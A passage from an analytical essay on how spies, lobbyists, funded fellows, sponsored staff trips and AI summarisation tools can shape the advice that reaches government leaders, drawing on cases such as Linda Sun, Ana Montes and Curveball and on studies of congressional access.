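The allegations against Linda Sun are mostly about influence, but no jury has accepted them. Sun worked for New York State for about 15 years, including as deputy diversity officer under Governor Andrew Cuomo and deputy chief of staff to Governor Kathy Hochul. In 2024 federal prosecutors charged her with acting as an unregistered agent of China and her husband, Chris Hu, with laundering the proceeds. Both pleaded not guilty, according to Newsday's *Linda Sun, ex-aide to New York governors Hochul and Cuomo*.

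In the indictment, the U.S. Department of Justice alleges that Sun kept Taiwan's representatives away from the governor's office at the request of the Chinese consulate. On 5 July 2019, Taiwan's office in New York invited Cuomo to a banquet with Taiwan's president the following week. Within minutes, prosecutors say, Sun forwarded the invitation to a consular official, and she texted him, "I already blocked it". She declined the next day, saying that Cuomo would be hosting a staff outing, which was in fact the day before the banquet. Prosecutors found no record that she had first checked Cuomo's schedule or sent the invitation to the staff who handled such requests.

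If this account is right, Sun took the decision away from Cuomo. Her lawyer, Kenneth Abell, told the jury that no New York governor had ever met a president of Taiwan and that Sun "was just being careful", Newsday reported. Both sides could be right, since an aide can take a decision away from a leader who would have decided the same way.

At other times Sun advised colleagues who had already seen the request. In January 2020 Taiwan's representative wrote to Cuomo about the island's presidential election and offered to forward his congratulations. When a colleague asked Sun what to do, she replied that a letter "would set off political firestorm". The advice may have been sensible, and the colleague was free to question it. But according to the prosecutors, Sun was hiding her work for the consulate, and her colleagues would have needed to know about it to judge her advice properly.

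Prosecutors also allege that she shaped what the governors said in public. In January 2021 she asked a consular official what Hochul, then lieutenant governor, should mention in a Lunar New Year video. He suggested holiday wishes and "nothing too political". Sun later told another official that Hochul's speechwriter insisted on mentioning the Uyghurs, a persecuted Muslim minority in China, and said she could not let this happen. Hochul's published message did not mention them.

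The holiday greeting is the closest that any of the three aides' cases comes to a documented change in what a leader did. Much of the evidence for Sun's part in it comes from what she told an official whose approval she wanted. A prosecutor told the jury that she had "bragged repeatedly" to her handlers. People who brag often exaggerate, so her messages are better evidence of whom she was trying to please than of how much she achieved.

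Two donations during the pandemic raise a similar problem. In April 2020, several Chinese foundations were donating 1,000 ventilators to New York's hospitals. A consular official told Sun to remind Cuomo to thank the Chinese government for facilitating the donation, and Cuomo publicly thanked the official the next day. Taiwan's government donated 200,000 masks that month, and Sun later told the consulate that there had been "no formal acknowledgment". The difference fits the prosecutors' account, but New York's hospitals were desperate for ventilators, and a governor without such an aide might also have given the ventilators more public attention than the masks.

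In the indictment, prosecutors also allege that in 2018 Sun wrote unauthorised letters, with a falsified Hochul signature, inviting officials from the Chinese province of Henan. The officials used the invitation to get visas, and Hochul met them that June. Abell said the prosecutors had produced no evidence that Sun forged the signature. Prosecutors also allege that in March 2020 she secretly let a consular official listen to a private state government call about the pandemic, which would be a breach of confidentiality whether or not she influenced the governors.

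In return, prosecutors said, Chinese representatives helped Hu's business get millions of dollars in deals and sent Sun's parents salted ducks cooked by an official's personal chef. *New Corruption Charges Delay Trial of Ex-Aide to Cuomo and Hochul* (Xu, 2025) reported that new corruption charges followed in June 2025. By the time of the trial, prosecutors were also accusing Sun of taking kickbacks to steer state contracts for masks and other medical supplies. The defence replied that New York was buying so freely that no supplier needed to bribe anyone.

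The jury began deliberating on 12 December 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Mistrial Declared for Ex-Hochul Aide Accused of Acting for China* (2025). Ten days later the jurors said they were deadlocked on all 19 counts, and the judge declared a mistrial, leaving the couple neither convicted nor acquitted. In January 2026 the judge set a retrial for 18 January 2027, unless the couple accepted a plea deal. Newsday reported that prosecutors had made formal plea offers to both, and that the defence lawyers might withdraw because their clients could not pay.

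### Ana Montes

An analyst can affect what leaders read without working in their offices. Ana Montes was already working for Cuba when she joined the Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's intelligence service, in 1985. She became its leading analyst on Cuba. The FBI arrested her in September 2001. She pleaded guilty the following year and received a 25-year sentence. She objected to US policy in Latin America and took little money from Cuba beyond her expenses.

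Montes admitted giving Cuba the identities of four American undercover officers. Michelle Van Cleave, a former head of US counterintelligence, told Congress in 2012 that Montes had compromised virtually everything the United States knew about Cuba and how it operated there.

Officials have said much less in public about Montes's effect on the assessments. The Defense Department's inspector general completed a review in 2005, but it covered how the agencies had tried to deter, detect and investigate her, and the published version is heavily redacted. The argument about her influence has centred on a 1998 Pentagon report, which concluded that Cuba's armed forces posed no significant military threat to the United States. John Bolton, then a senior State Department official, said in 2002 that Montes had helped to draft it and suggested that this was one reason the government had underestimated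 Cuba.

Her part in the report is a good reason to recheck its conclusion, but does not make it wrong. The DIA had coordinated the text with the CIA, the State Department's intelligence bureau and other agencies. Cuba's forces had also shrunk badly after Soviet aid ended, so a loyal analyst could easily have reached the same view. Defense Secretary William Cohen added his own caution in his covering letter to Congress, saying he remained concerned about Cuba's intelligence activities and its potential to develop biological weapons.

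Montes could also have misled leaders through loyal analysts. Once Cuba knew how American agencies gathered information, it could hide things from them or plant false information for them to find. Her colleagues would then have drawn honest conclusions from bad evidence. Removing Montes's own sentences from old assessments would not correct those errors.

### Curveball

A false account of Iraqi weapons reached the United Nations Security Council without any American official having to be disloyal. Rafid Ahmed Alwan al-Janabi, an Iraqi chemical engineer, arrived in Germany in 1999 and applied for asylum. He told the BND, Germany's foreign intelligence service, that Iraq had put laboratories on trucks to make biological weapons. American agencies knew him as "Curveball". A US presidential commission on intelligence about weapons of mass destruction, led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb,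 traced his story in a 2005 report.

The BND would not let the Americans question him, but it sent reports of its interviews to the DIA's human intelligence branch. Between January 2000 and September 2001 that branch circulated almost 100 reports based on what he had said. It saw itself as a conduit and did not check whether he was telling the truth, so no American had vetted him when the reports went out.

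One American, a Defense Department official working with the CIA, did meet Curveball, at a medical examination in May 2000. The official thought Curveball had a hangover and was surprised that he spoke English, because the Germans had said he did not. The reports sent out did not include these misgivings. In 2002 another allied service told the CIA that it was inclined to believe much of Curveball's story, but that some of his behaviour was typical of a fabricator.

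The US estimate of October 2002 nevertheless stated that Iraq had mobile plants for producing biological agents. The commission found that this judgment rested almost entirely on one man, Curveball, whom American intelligence officers had never been able to question. Readers of the estimate could not see this, which made it a severe case of uncertainty absorption.

That autumn the head of the CIA's European division asked a German intelligence official for access to Curveball. By the division chief's account, the official advised against it and said that Curveball might be a fabricator. In December the division's officers argued about this with the CIA's weapons analysts. The analysts believed Curveball because his account was detailed and technically plausible, and other information seemed to support it. One of the officers objected that Curveball could have found the supporting details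 in public sources, but the analysts' view prevailed.

The objection was strong. A trained chemical engineer could describe a workable laboratory without having seen one, so technical detail did little to distinguish a witness from a liar. Checking claims that the source could not have worked out for himself would have been a better test. He had said, for example, that trucks drove in and out of one end of a building, but satellite images showed a wall in the way. Analysts explained the wall as a possible Iraqi deception instead of counting it as evidence against him.

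In January 2003, as officials prepared a speech for Colin Powell, the secretary of state, the CIA's station in Germany warned that nobody had been able to verify Curveball's information. The division chief later said he had also warned the CIA's deputy director and, on the night before the speech, its director, George Tenet. Both men told the commission they did not remember any such warning. On 5 February Powell told the Security Council about the mobile laboratories and cited an eyewitness.

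Powell described three more sources as support, which made the claim sound far safer to his audience than a single source would have. One was an Iraqi defector whom the DIA had declared a fabricator in May 2002. But the DIA had not withdrawn his earlier report, and the people preparing the speech did not connect it with the warning. At least two of the four sources were unreliable, and people inside the US government already had reason to know it.

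CIA officers finally questioned Curveball in March 2004, and the agency withdrew his reports that May. In 2011 he told The Guardian that he had made the story up.

Curveball changed what American leaders saw and what Powell told the world. It is less clear whether he changed the decision to invade. The Senate Intelligence Committee's 2004 report quotes an email that a CIA official wrote the day before Powell's speech, in reply to doubts about Curveball. The official wrote that the war would happen whatever Curveball had or had not said. The Bush administration also had other arguments, including claims about nuclear weapons. A false source can give leaders a better case for something they already mean to do, and they then have little reason to look for flaws in that case.

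### The agents nobody has found

These five cases are a poor sample of what happens in leaders' offices because they include only people who came to the authorities' attention. The spies did so mostly through contact with their handlers. West German investigators connected Guillaume with old Stasi radio messages congratulating an agent's family on their birthdays. ICIJ reported that the judge in Guo's case cited wiretapped conversations. The case against Sun relies heavily on her messages to the consulate. A colleague did report Montes in 1996 because of her behaviour, but a security officer interviewed her and took the matter no further, and she spied for five more years.

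An adviser who slanted briefings and seldom contacted a handler would leave much less evidence than one who stole documents. Suppose that ten aides steal documents and ten others only slant their advice. If investigators catch five of the thieves but only one of the others, theft will look five times as common as slanted advice, even though the two are equally common. These numbers are invented and the real detection rates are unknown, but any gap between the rates would make the more easily detected behavior look relatively more common than it is.

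Prosecutors can charge an aide with passing documents to a foreign service, taking bribes or failing to register as a foreign agent. Giving bad advice is not a crime in itself, and a court can usually convict a spy without deciding whether the spy's advice changed a leader's mind.

Which cases become public also depends on luck. Gabriele Gast joined the BND as an analyst in 1973, five years after becoming an East German agent. A defector exposed her only in 1990, as East Germany was collapsing. Without that collapse, she might have retired with a good record. Her case shows that an agent can work undetected as an analyst for 17 years, but not how many others have done so.

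Publicly known cases can also make agents look more influential than they are, because a spy in a chancellor's office is more likely to become famous than one whose reports nobody reads. The public record therefore shows that such agents exist, but it cannot be used to estimate how many there are or how much they usually achieve.

### Suspicion of loyal staff

Hidden agents are hard to count, but if they are rare, suspecting everyone who resembles a known agent would mostly implicate innocent people. If one aide in 1,000 is an agent, a screening method that catches 90% of agents and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else would flag nine agents and about 500 innocent people among 10,000 aides. Fewer than one in 50 of those flagged would be agents. A rule based on national origin would do worse, since it would flag every loyal aide of that origin and miss every agent of any other.

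Screening by national origin would have missed Montes, an American citizen of Puerto Rican descent, and Gast, who was West German. Guillaume had come from East Germany, but so had more than two and a half million others before the Berlin Wall went up in 1961. Guo and Sun are both naturalised citizens born in China, but two prominent cases are almost no evidence about the loyalty of the many other people with that background who work in government.

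Sherry Chen, a Chinese-born American, was a hydrologist at the US National Weather Service. FBI agents arrested her in 2014 over her use of a database on dams and a meeting with a Chinese official who was a former classmate. Prosecutors dropped all charges within months, before trial, but her department dismissed her. It settled with her in 2022. The same year, the Justice Department ended its China Initiative, a programme against Chinese espionage and theft of trade secrets. Matthew Olsen, the official in charge, said he had found no bias in the prosecutors' decisions, but that the programme had fed a damaging perception that the government treated people with ties to China differently.

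This kind of suspicion also harms leaders. Krah told the court that he had hired Guo partly because the AfD lacked people with trade expertise, and Sun's job included contact with Asian communities and their consulates. Governments need staff who can read a foreign newspaper or call a consulate, and such staff will have contacts that look incriminating when listed. If they avoid those contacts to protect themselves, the leader hears less about the country and relies more on people who know it less well.

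## Lobbying, funded posts and biased advice

Most people who try to influence a leader's staff do so legally. Lobbyists ask for meetings, companies invite aides to see their products, and foundations pay experts to work in government offices. Unlike secret agents such as Guillaume, they argue openly for what they or their clients want and usually say whom they work for, though it can be hard to find out who funds them. Many sincerely believe their advice is good.

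Lawful and sincere advice can still mislead a leader if it all comes from people with the same interests. Aides who know an adviser's interests can allow for them, but they will learn less than they could from an impartial adviser.

### How much a biased adviser can convey

The economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed why in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). To apply their model to the health minister's antibiotic stockpile, let 0 stand for buying nothing and 1 for buying a year's supply. The minister's ideal size is x, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. An adviser knows x but would prefer x + b. The minister knows b but not x, hears the adviser's message and decides how much to buy. Each loses the square of the distance between the purchase and their own ideal size.

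Let b be 0.05, or about 18 days' supply. If the minister believed exact figures, the adviser would add 18 days to each one. A minister who expected this would subtract 18 days, the adviser would then add more, and the figures would become uninformative.

The adviser can still be believed when speaking in broad categories. To exaggerate, the adviser would have to jump a whole category, and the minister might then buy far more than even the adviser wants. The adviser can convey at most N categories, where N is the largest whole number for which

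2N(N − 1)b < 1

With b = 0.05, the left side is 0.6 for three categories and 1.2 for four, so there can be at most three categories. At each boundary the adviser must be indifferent between the two neighbouring messages, which makes each category 4b = 0.2 wider than the one below it. The three widths add up to 1, so the lowest category is 0.4 / 3 ≈ 0.13 wide and the boundaries are near 0.13 and 0.47.

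| Adviser's message | Best stockpile for the minister | What the minister buys |
|---|---|---|
| "Small" | 0 to 0.13 (up to 49 days) | 0.07 (24 days) |
| "Medium" | 0.13 to 0.47 (49 to 170 days) | 0.30 (110 days) |
| "Large" | 0.47 to 1 (170 to 365 days) | 0.73 (268 days) |

Suppose the right stockpile is 40 days' supply, so the adviser wants 58. If the adviser says "small", the minister buys 24 days' supply, 34 fewer than the adviser wants. If the adviser says "medium", the minister buys 110, which is 52 more than the adviser wants. The adviser therefore truthfully says "small".

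The top category is four times as wide as the bottom one. The minister learns least when the adviser's recommendation matches their existing leaning, and most when an enthusiast for stockpiles says that hardly any stock is needed.

At b = 0.25, the left side is exactly 1 for two categories. It must be less than 1, so the adviser can convey nothing, even though the adviser knows the exact answer and wants only three months' more supply than the minister does.

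In this model, the bias makes advice vague but does not mislead the minister, whose purchases are the right size on average. With b = 0.05, the minister's typical (root-mean-square) error is about 46 days, compared with 105 days without advice. If the minister let the adviser decide, the error would be 18 days every time. Trusting a slightly biased expert can therefore work better than discounting their advice. If b were 0.3, letting the adviser decide would be worse than getting no advice.

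Crawford and Sobel assumed a single adviser who speaks once, knows the truth exactly and faces no penalty for lying, and a minister who cannot check the advice. Real ministers can ask for the evidence, consult someone with the opposite interest or stop listening to people who have misled them, so they can learn more than the model allows. But the model also assumes that the minister knows exactly how biased the adviser is, which real ministers often don't.

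### Meetings for donors

Advisers also need someone to listen to them. In the summer of 2013 CREDO Action, a liberal campaign group, asked 191 members of the US House of Representatives, all from one party, for meetings about a bill to ban a chemical. About a dozen of the group's members in each district had agreed to attend, and all had given money to political campaigns. Kalla and Broockman (2016), in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, used these requests as a field experiment. A random third of the offices received an email describing the visitors as "local campaign donors", and the rest received the same email describing them as "local constituents".

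Eight of the 64 offices told that the visitors were donors (12.5%) offered a meeting with the member of Congress or the chief of staff, compared with three of the other 127 (2.4%). A gap this large would rarely arise by chance (p = 0.006), but its true size is uncertain because there were only 11 such meetings. The word "donors" mainly affected how senior a person the visitors met, since the chance of getting any meeting was similar for donors (48.4%) and constituents (43.3%).

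The email did not say that the visitors had given money to that particular member. Staff may have hoped for future donations, or thought that donors cared more or knew more about the bill. Kalla and Broockman could not tell these motives apart. Whatever the motive, a group without donors would have found it harder to reach senior people.

Nine members became sponsors of the bill during the study, in equal proportions from the two groups, and the House never voted on it. With so few sponsors, the experiment could not have detected a moderate effect on support for the bill. It provides good evidence that donors get better access, but almost none about whether they get the laws they want.

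### What congressional staff believe about the public

A chief of staff can pass on a visitor's view long after the meeting. *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress* (Hertel-Fernandez, Mildenberger and Stokes, 2018) reports an August 2016 survey of chiefs of staff and legislative directors, the aides who turn information from many sources into recommendations for members of Congress. The survey received answers from 101 people in 91 offices, a response rate of 9.6%. The respondents resembled other senior staff in most respects, but 54% worked for Democrats, compared with 43% of senior staff overall.

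The aides estimated what share of their constituents supported five policies: background checks on gun sales, limits on carbon dioxide emissions, repeal of the Affordable Care Act (President Obama's health reform), infrastructure spending and a higher minimum wage. Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues compared these guesses with estimates of local opinion from large public surveys. Support was underestimated by 91% of the aides for background checks and by 78% for carbon limits. Every Democratic aide underestimated support for repealing the health reform, and nearly every Republican aide overestimated it. On all five policies, the aides' guesses leaned toward their own opinions.

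Over 80% of these aides said that constituents' opinions or messages were extremely or very important to their advice. More experienced aides were no more accurate, and a close election made little difference.

Aides who relied more on business and conservative groups than on unions and liberal groups made larger errors about public opinion. Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues warn that this is only a correlation and that they could not separate the effect of business groups from that of conservative ones. The result may also depend on which policies were chosen. On four of the five, most aides thought the public was less liberal than it was, so a liberal group that exaggerated public support could have made aides more accurate by accident. Business groups might have looked better informed on policies where the public was more conservative than aides assumed.

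The survey also contained two experiments. In the first, each item on a list described developing "a new perspective" on a policy in the past year after speaking with a certain kind of person or group. Aides said how many items were true of them, without saying which. Half the aides saw four items, which named a business representative, a union representative, and a staffer from each party. The other half also saw a fifth, which named a group that had given money to their member's campaign. The first half agreed with 2.84 items on average and the second half with 3.30, which implies that about 45% of aides would have agreed with the fifth item.

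Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues summarize this as 45% of senior staff having changed their opinion about legislation after a group donated to their member. The question the aides were asked doesn't support a claim that strong. Someone can gain a new perspective by learning a fact, without changing their opinion, and the aides were not asked whether the donation played a part. The estimate is also very imprecise, with a standard error of 27 percentage points and a 95% confidence interval from below zero to about 98%.

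Aides agreed with an average of 2.84 of the other four items, or about 71%. Taken at face value, this means conversations with donor groups gave aides new perspectives less often than their other conversations did. This does not show that donors are harmless, because they may get more of those conversations, as the CREDO experiment suggests.

In the second experiment, aides imagined receiving letters about a bill. When the letters came from employees of a large local company, 62% of aides thought them very or somewhat representative of constituents' opinions, compared with 34% for letters from ordinary constituents and 29% for letters from members of a nonprofit citizens' group. Each version went to between 17 and 36 aides, and Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues had not registered their hypotheses in advance. Employees' and constituents' letters did not clearly differ in how much aides said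 the letters would influence their advice. Still, the gap in perceived representativeness is large enough to suggest that companies can gain credibility by having their workers write. With real mass mail, an office must also ask whether the people who signed the letters wrote them.

### Horizon fellows in Congress

Aides probably depend most on outsiders for subjects they don't know well, such as AI. Irwin (2026) reported in *Rep. Nathaniel Moran is hiring a dedicated AI staffer* that in October 2026 no member of the House appeared to employ anyone to work only on AI. Moran, a Republican, was recruiting what looked like the first such aide.

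The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit, pays for people with technical knowledge to work in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023) describes about ten weeks of part-time training followed by a placement of a year or two, during which most fellows received $105,000 a year. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a foundation financed mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, launched the programme in 2022 with almost $3 million.

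In the autumn of 2023, Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that four senators each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Three of them were leading the work on AI legislation for Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader. The fourth, Richard Blumenthal, wanted to require companies to get a licence to develop advanced AI, and his fellow had come straight from OpenAI.

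Critics saw a conflict of interest. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, Moskovitz had invested in OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, and a senior officer of the foundation sat on Anthropic's board. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told Politico that fellows should not work on issues where their funder has specific policy interests. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that a focus on threats to human survival would distract Congress from harms AI was already causing. She also thought licences would protect the companies that already led the field.

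Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the programme pursued no policy goals, did not screen applicants for belief in long-term risks and did not direct fellows to particular offices. He told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that Horizon refuses money from donors who want to influence specific policies. Horizon also says it takes no corporate funding, according to fundsforNGOs. Mike Levine, a spokesperson for Open Philanthropy, called the idea of a financial motive "misguided". Senator Martin Heinrich's office said its fellow always worked under senior staff.

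Supporters also point to the shortage of experts, which many critics accept is real. Zwetsloot said that government offices need their own specialists partly to avoid being overpowered by corporate lobbyists, and that he hoped programmes like his would one day be unnecessary. If Congress turned the fellows away, its members might rely more on companies, whose interest in the rules is at least as great, so the advice would not necessarily be more neutral.

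The financial accusation is hard to weigh because the two sides disagree about whom licensing would help. Raji expected it to favour OpenAI and Anthropic. Levine argued that it would impose costs on those companies in particular and so help smaller competitors. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had urged Congress to require licences, while Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark opposed them. The minister in Crawford and Sobel's model knows how far the adviser's wishes differ from the minister's own, but a senator hearing these arguments could not even be sure of the direction of an adviser's bias.

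Moskovitz promised to put any returns from Anthropic into philanthropy. In 2025 he moved his stake, reportedly worth about $500 million by then, to his charity, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). That weakens the suspicion that he wanted to enrich himself, but the charity still has more to spend when Anthropic does well.

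The foundation's interest in policy is clearer, since it openly wanted the government to take catastrophic risks from AI seriously. A funder with that aim doesn't have to instruct the people it pays for if they already agree. In an August 2022 document, Open Philanthropy said the fellowship would consider candidates who shared the foundation's interest in global catastrophic risks, but also that the programme valued ideological diversity and expected no particular worldview. Levine said the foundation had played no active part in choosing or placing fellows. Comparing the views of accepted and rejected applicants would help to show whether selection favoured people who agreed with the foundation, but neither side cites such a comparison.

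Horizon has grown since then. Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) advertises a community of more than 100 fellows and alumni. Horizon's funders have also become harder to identify. In the tax filings listed in Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, the largest grants for 2024 came from the National Philanthropic Trust ($7.5 million) and Vanguard Charitable ($3.4 million). Both pass on other donors' money, so an aide cannot tell from their names whose wishes to take into account.

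The critics also have interests. Researchers and civil rights groups who work on present harms compete with Open Philanthropy for Congress's limited attention, and in September 2023 several of them held their own briefing on Capitol Hill. Their warnings may be right, but an aide should treat their advice with the same caution as a Horizon fellow's.

### Company tours for congressional staff

AI companies have more direct ways to reach the same aides. The Innovative Future Collective, a nonprofit founded in December 2024, has taken congressional staff to visit AI companies in San Francisco, Los Angeles, New York and London. *AI Lobbyists Are Flying Congressional Staffers Around the Country on Luxury Trips* (Moore, 2026) found that 12 of the 15 members of the collective's advisory committee were current or recent corporate lobbyists. At least six had lobbied for AI companies or their investors,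 including OpenAI and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz.

The group does not disclose its donors, but Google and Amazon list it among the organisations they fund, according to *Democrats' Fundraisers Are Also Running AI's Congressional Access Operation* (Shaw, 2026). Its founders also raise money for Democratic Senate campaigns, so a senator's aide on one of these trips may be the guest of people who matter to the senator's re-election. The group calls the trips educational and says it "does not engage in advocacy".

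In February 2026 a lawyer who works on AI regulation for the House Energy and Commerce Committee went on one of the trips, a three-day visit to Los Angeles. The sponsor's disclosure to the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) lists the cost as $1,686 per traveller, including two nights in a hotel. The agenda scheduled all the visits and demonstrations for one day, with the drone maker AeroVironment, Disney, Universal, the data company Snowflake and a virtual reality firm. Apart from the organiser's briefing, every listed speaker worked for one of these companies. The House ethics committee had approved the trip in advance.

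The host companies had different interests. Disney's session was to cover protecting creators' rights, on which film studios and AI developers often disagree. An earlier trip was more varied. According to the U.S. House of Representatives' *Traveler Form* and its attachments, the organisers invited 23 officials to San Francisco in June 2025, including aides to the leaders of both parties in the House. The planned programme included a talk by Altman, a demonstration at Anthropic, and visits to a Stanford laboratory and a public hospital.

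Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety was scheduled as a dinner speaker. The center had organised a public warning about extinction from AI and received $5.2 million from Open Philanthropy. So the industry's trip gave time to the same concern that Horizon's critics accuse Open Philanthropy of promoting, which counts against treating the fellowships and trips as tools of two opposing camps.

The organisers choose what the aides see on the trips, so the claim that the trips involve no advocacy may be accurate only in the narrow sense that nobody has to mention a bill. An aide who spends a day watching AI help surgeons or film-makers will have vivid examples of its benefits and perhaps none of its failures. The aide may then write an honest briefing that leaves out the failures, much as Facit's salesmen honestly reported what their remaining customers thought. A funder who chooses which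 experts to pay for can likewise influence aides without telling them anything false.

Under House and Senate rules, company-sponsored trips can generally last no more than a day, and lobbyists may not play a significant part in organising them. These limits do not apply to nonprofits, according to Politico's *Lobbyists exploit massive loophole to wine and dine lawmakers aides* (2024). Funding trips through nonprofits is a much older practice than the AI industry. The Congressional Institute, a nonprofit funded by business groups and other interests, paid for more than 4,200 trips between 2012 and 2023, nearly all taken by Republican staff.

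Privately funded trips about AI have become more common. LegiStorm's *Privately financed travel increasingly focused on AI* (2024) counted 89 partway through 2024, at a total cost of nearly $500,000. Academic institutions have hosted many of them, including Stanford's training course for congressional staff. Moore's *Congressional Staff Mingled With AI Giants Over Summer Break* (2025) reported that staff went on sponsored trips featuring Google, Meta, Palantir and SpaceX during the August 2025 recess.

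One Horizon fellow's salary in 2023 would have paid for about 60 places on the Los Angeles trip. The trip gives a sponsor a day of many aides' attention, while a fellow works in one office for a year and may stay. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, which argues for donating to Horizon, says that every fellow who had completed the programme went on to work in policy or public service.

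### From access to changed policy

There is good evidence that Horizon fellows worked in influential offices and that companies met the aides who handle AI legislation, but much less evidence of what either group achieved. At least two fellows attended a closed Senate forum on AI in September 2023, and an Open Philanthropy web page said that fellows would help to draft legislation. But Senator Todd Young's office told Politico that its fellow had little to do with AI policy, and the Senate Commerce Committee's fellow had worked mainly on a law about semiconductors and research. None of the reports on the fellowships or the trips identifies a legal provision that would have been different without them.

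Comparing offices with and without a fellow would not show whether the fellow made a difference. Fellows and offices choose each other, so an office with a fellow probably cared about AI already. Aides who accept a tour may also be more interested in the industry than those who decline. Kalla and Broockman avoided this problem by assigning the two emails at random, but nobody seems to have randomly assigned fellowships or tours.

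The best-documented link between a funded expert and a policy involves a different organisation, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Its founding director, Jason Matheny, joined the White House in 2021 and brought in Ben Buchanan, a senior colleague from CSET, to help with AI policy. Documents that the Washington Examiner obtained show that Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary and that the government reimbursed it. Open Philanthropy had provided almost all of CSET's funding, $97 million between 2019 and 2021.

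Buchanan played a leading part in restricting exports of advanced chips to China. Anthropic later urged the Trump administration to keep the restrictions. Senator Ted Cruz had complained in 2024 that AI experts on such arrangements were shaping policy to benefit their organisations' funders. Buchanan told the Washington Examiner that he had obeyed the law and the ethics rules, and that he had answered only to the president and his senior staff.

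In this case, an expert from a centre that Open Philanthropy funded helped change policy, but there is no evidence that the funding affected his advice. Buchanan says he has worked for American leadership in AI throughout his career, and donors often support people who already agree with them. The money may still have mattered by giving people with his views a prominent place to work, from which the White House could recruit them. A donor can influence policy this way without changing anyone's mind, and the leader may never hear from equally able experts whom no one chose to fund.

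## AI tools in the briefing chain and the errors they make unprovoked

An AI assistant can mislead a leader's staff by summarising a document badly, even when nobody is trying to influence them as a lobbyist or funder would. Such tools now help to prepare papers for ministers, intelligence officials and members of Congress.

### What government staff use

The UK government has published detailed records of several of its tools. The best known was Redbox, named after the red boxes in which ministers receive their papers. It let civil servants use a language model to summarise or redraft documents. In February 2025 about 2,000 people were using it in the Cabinet Office, the prime minister's office at No 10 and the science and technology department, DSIT. DSIT reported that Redbox had processed 7,000 documents that month. It eventually had more than 6,000 users, according to *Building better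 government*, a page by the government's AI developers. The developers retired Redbox in 2025 because departments could by then use commercial assistants such as Microsoft's Copilot and Google's Gemini.

The business and trade department kept its own version, which Dennen and Chernbumroong (2026) describe in *From Redbox to DBT Assist*. One of its functions checks the clarity and evidence of submissions, the papers in which officials ask ministers for a decision. Officials may put an AI-generated summary into a submission, but "their name is on it". In the invented antibiotics case, nobody had put their name to the assistant's claim. Having a named official helps if that person has read the original document.

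Other tools work further from the minister. Minute transcribes and summarises meetings, and 400 people in 22 local councils took part in a trial of it. Consult sorts public responses to government consultations into themes. It has handled 38 consultations for ten departments, and the UK Government plans to offer it to every central department from 2027. Parlex searches and analyses the parliamentary record, and reached the Cabinet Office and No 10 in November 2025. Its current status is unclear because a minister told a parliamentary committee that the pilot had closed, according to Global Government Forum's *UK closes AI pilots amid 'strategic changes' to prioritise legacy tech overhaul* (2026), but in July 2026 the developers' page still listed more than 700 active users.

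The CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, said in April 2026 that the agency had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* does not identify the report's subject or readers. Ellis also announced AI "coworkers" that would help analysts draft key judgments, edit their text and check it against the agency's standards. He said they would not do the analysts' thinking. But key judgments are the conclusions at the front of an assessment, and a busy reader may read nothing else. An analyst who starts from an AI draft has to notice any omissions, which is harder than correcting the text.

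The US House of Representatives barred its staff from using Copilot in March 2024 because it might leak data. In September 2025 the Speaker, Mike Johnson, announced a one-year pilot that would offer a version of Copilot to up to 6,000 staff.

Governments generally expect the person using the tool to catch its errors. Under every response, Redbox displayed a reminder that language models make mistakes. Britain's Ministry of Defence also leaves individual staff to verify AI output and does not centrally track the use of AI in policy documents, according to *UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents* (Thomas, 2026). A defence minister who wanted to know which papers contained AI-generated text would have to ask the people who wrote them.

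### Leaders who ask a chatbot themselves

A leader who consults a chatbot directly loses even that check. In March 2025 New Scientist obtained some of the questions that Peter Kyle, then the UK's technology secretary, had put to ChatGPT. He asked which podcasts he should appear on and what "quantum" and "antimatter" meant, according to City AM's *Tech secretary Peter Kyle asks ChatGPT about UK businesses, AI and podcasts*. He also asked why small and medium-sized businesses were slow to adopt AI, and got a list of ten reasons, as Villegas (2025) reported in *Technology secretary turns to AI for advice, FOI reveals*. A bad definition of antimatter would do little harm, but the question about businesses concerned his own department's policy on AI, and an AI company's product answered it. There is no evidence that the answer was slanted or that it changed what he did.

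In August 2025 Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, told the newspaper Dagens industri that he often used ChatGPT and the French assistant Le Chat for a second opinion. He asked them what others had done and whether to consider the opposite course. His spokesman said that he did not enter sensitive information, a precaution that protects confidentiality but does not ensure good answers.

The public knows about Kyle's questions because New Scientist persisted. His department, DSIT, refused the magazine's first request, for his whole ChatGPT history, because someone would have had to separate the official material from the rest. DSIT then suggested a narrower request, which succeeded. It later refused a request for ministers' chatbot records because finding them would take more than 24 hours of work (DSIT's *Response* (2025) gives the cost limit as £600). It also refused a similar request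 about its staff (DSIT's *Records of interactions with ChatGPT* (2025)).

Departments also told New Scientist that they did not keep what civil servants had typed into Redbox, according to Mishcon de Reya's *UK Government use of AI* (2025). DSIT's record of the tool describes a 30-day store that even administrators could not read. But the business and trade department, DBT, kept a copy of every interaction with its version, so its investigators could trace a false sentence in a briefing to the tool or to the official who edited its output. In the other departments, that evidence would be gone within a month.

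### Wrong answers about the news

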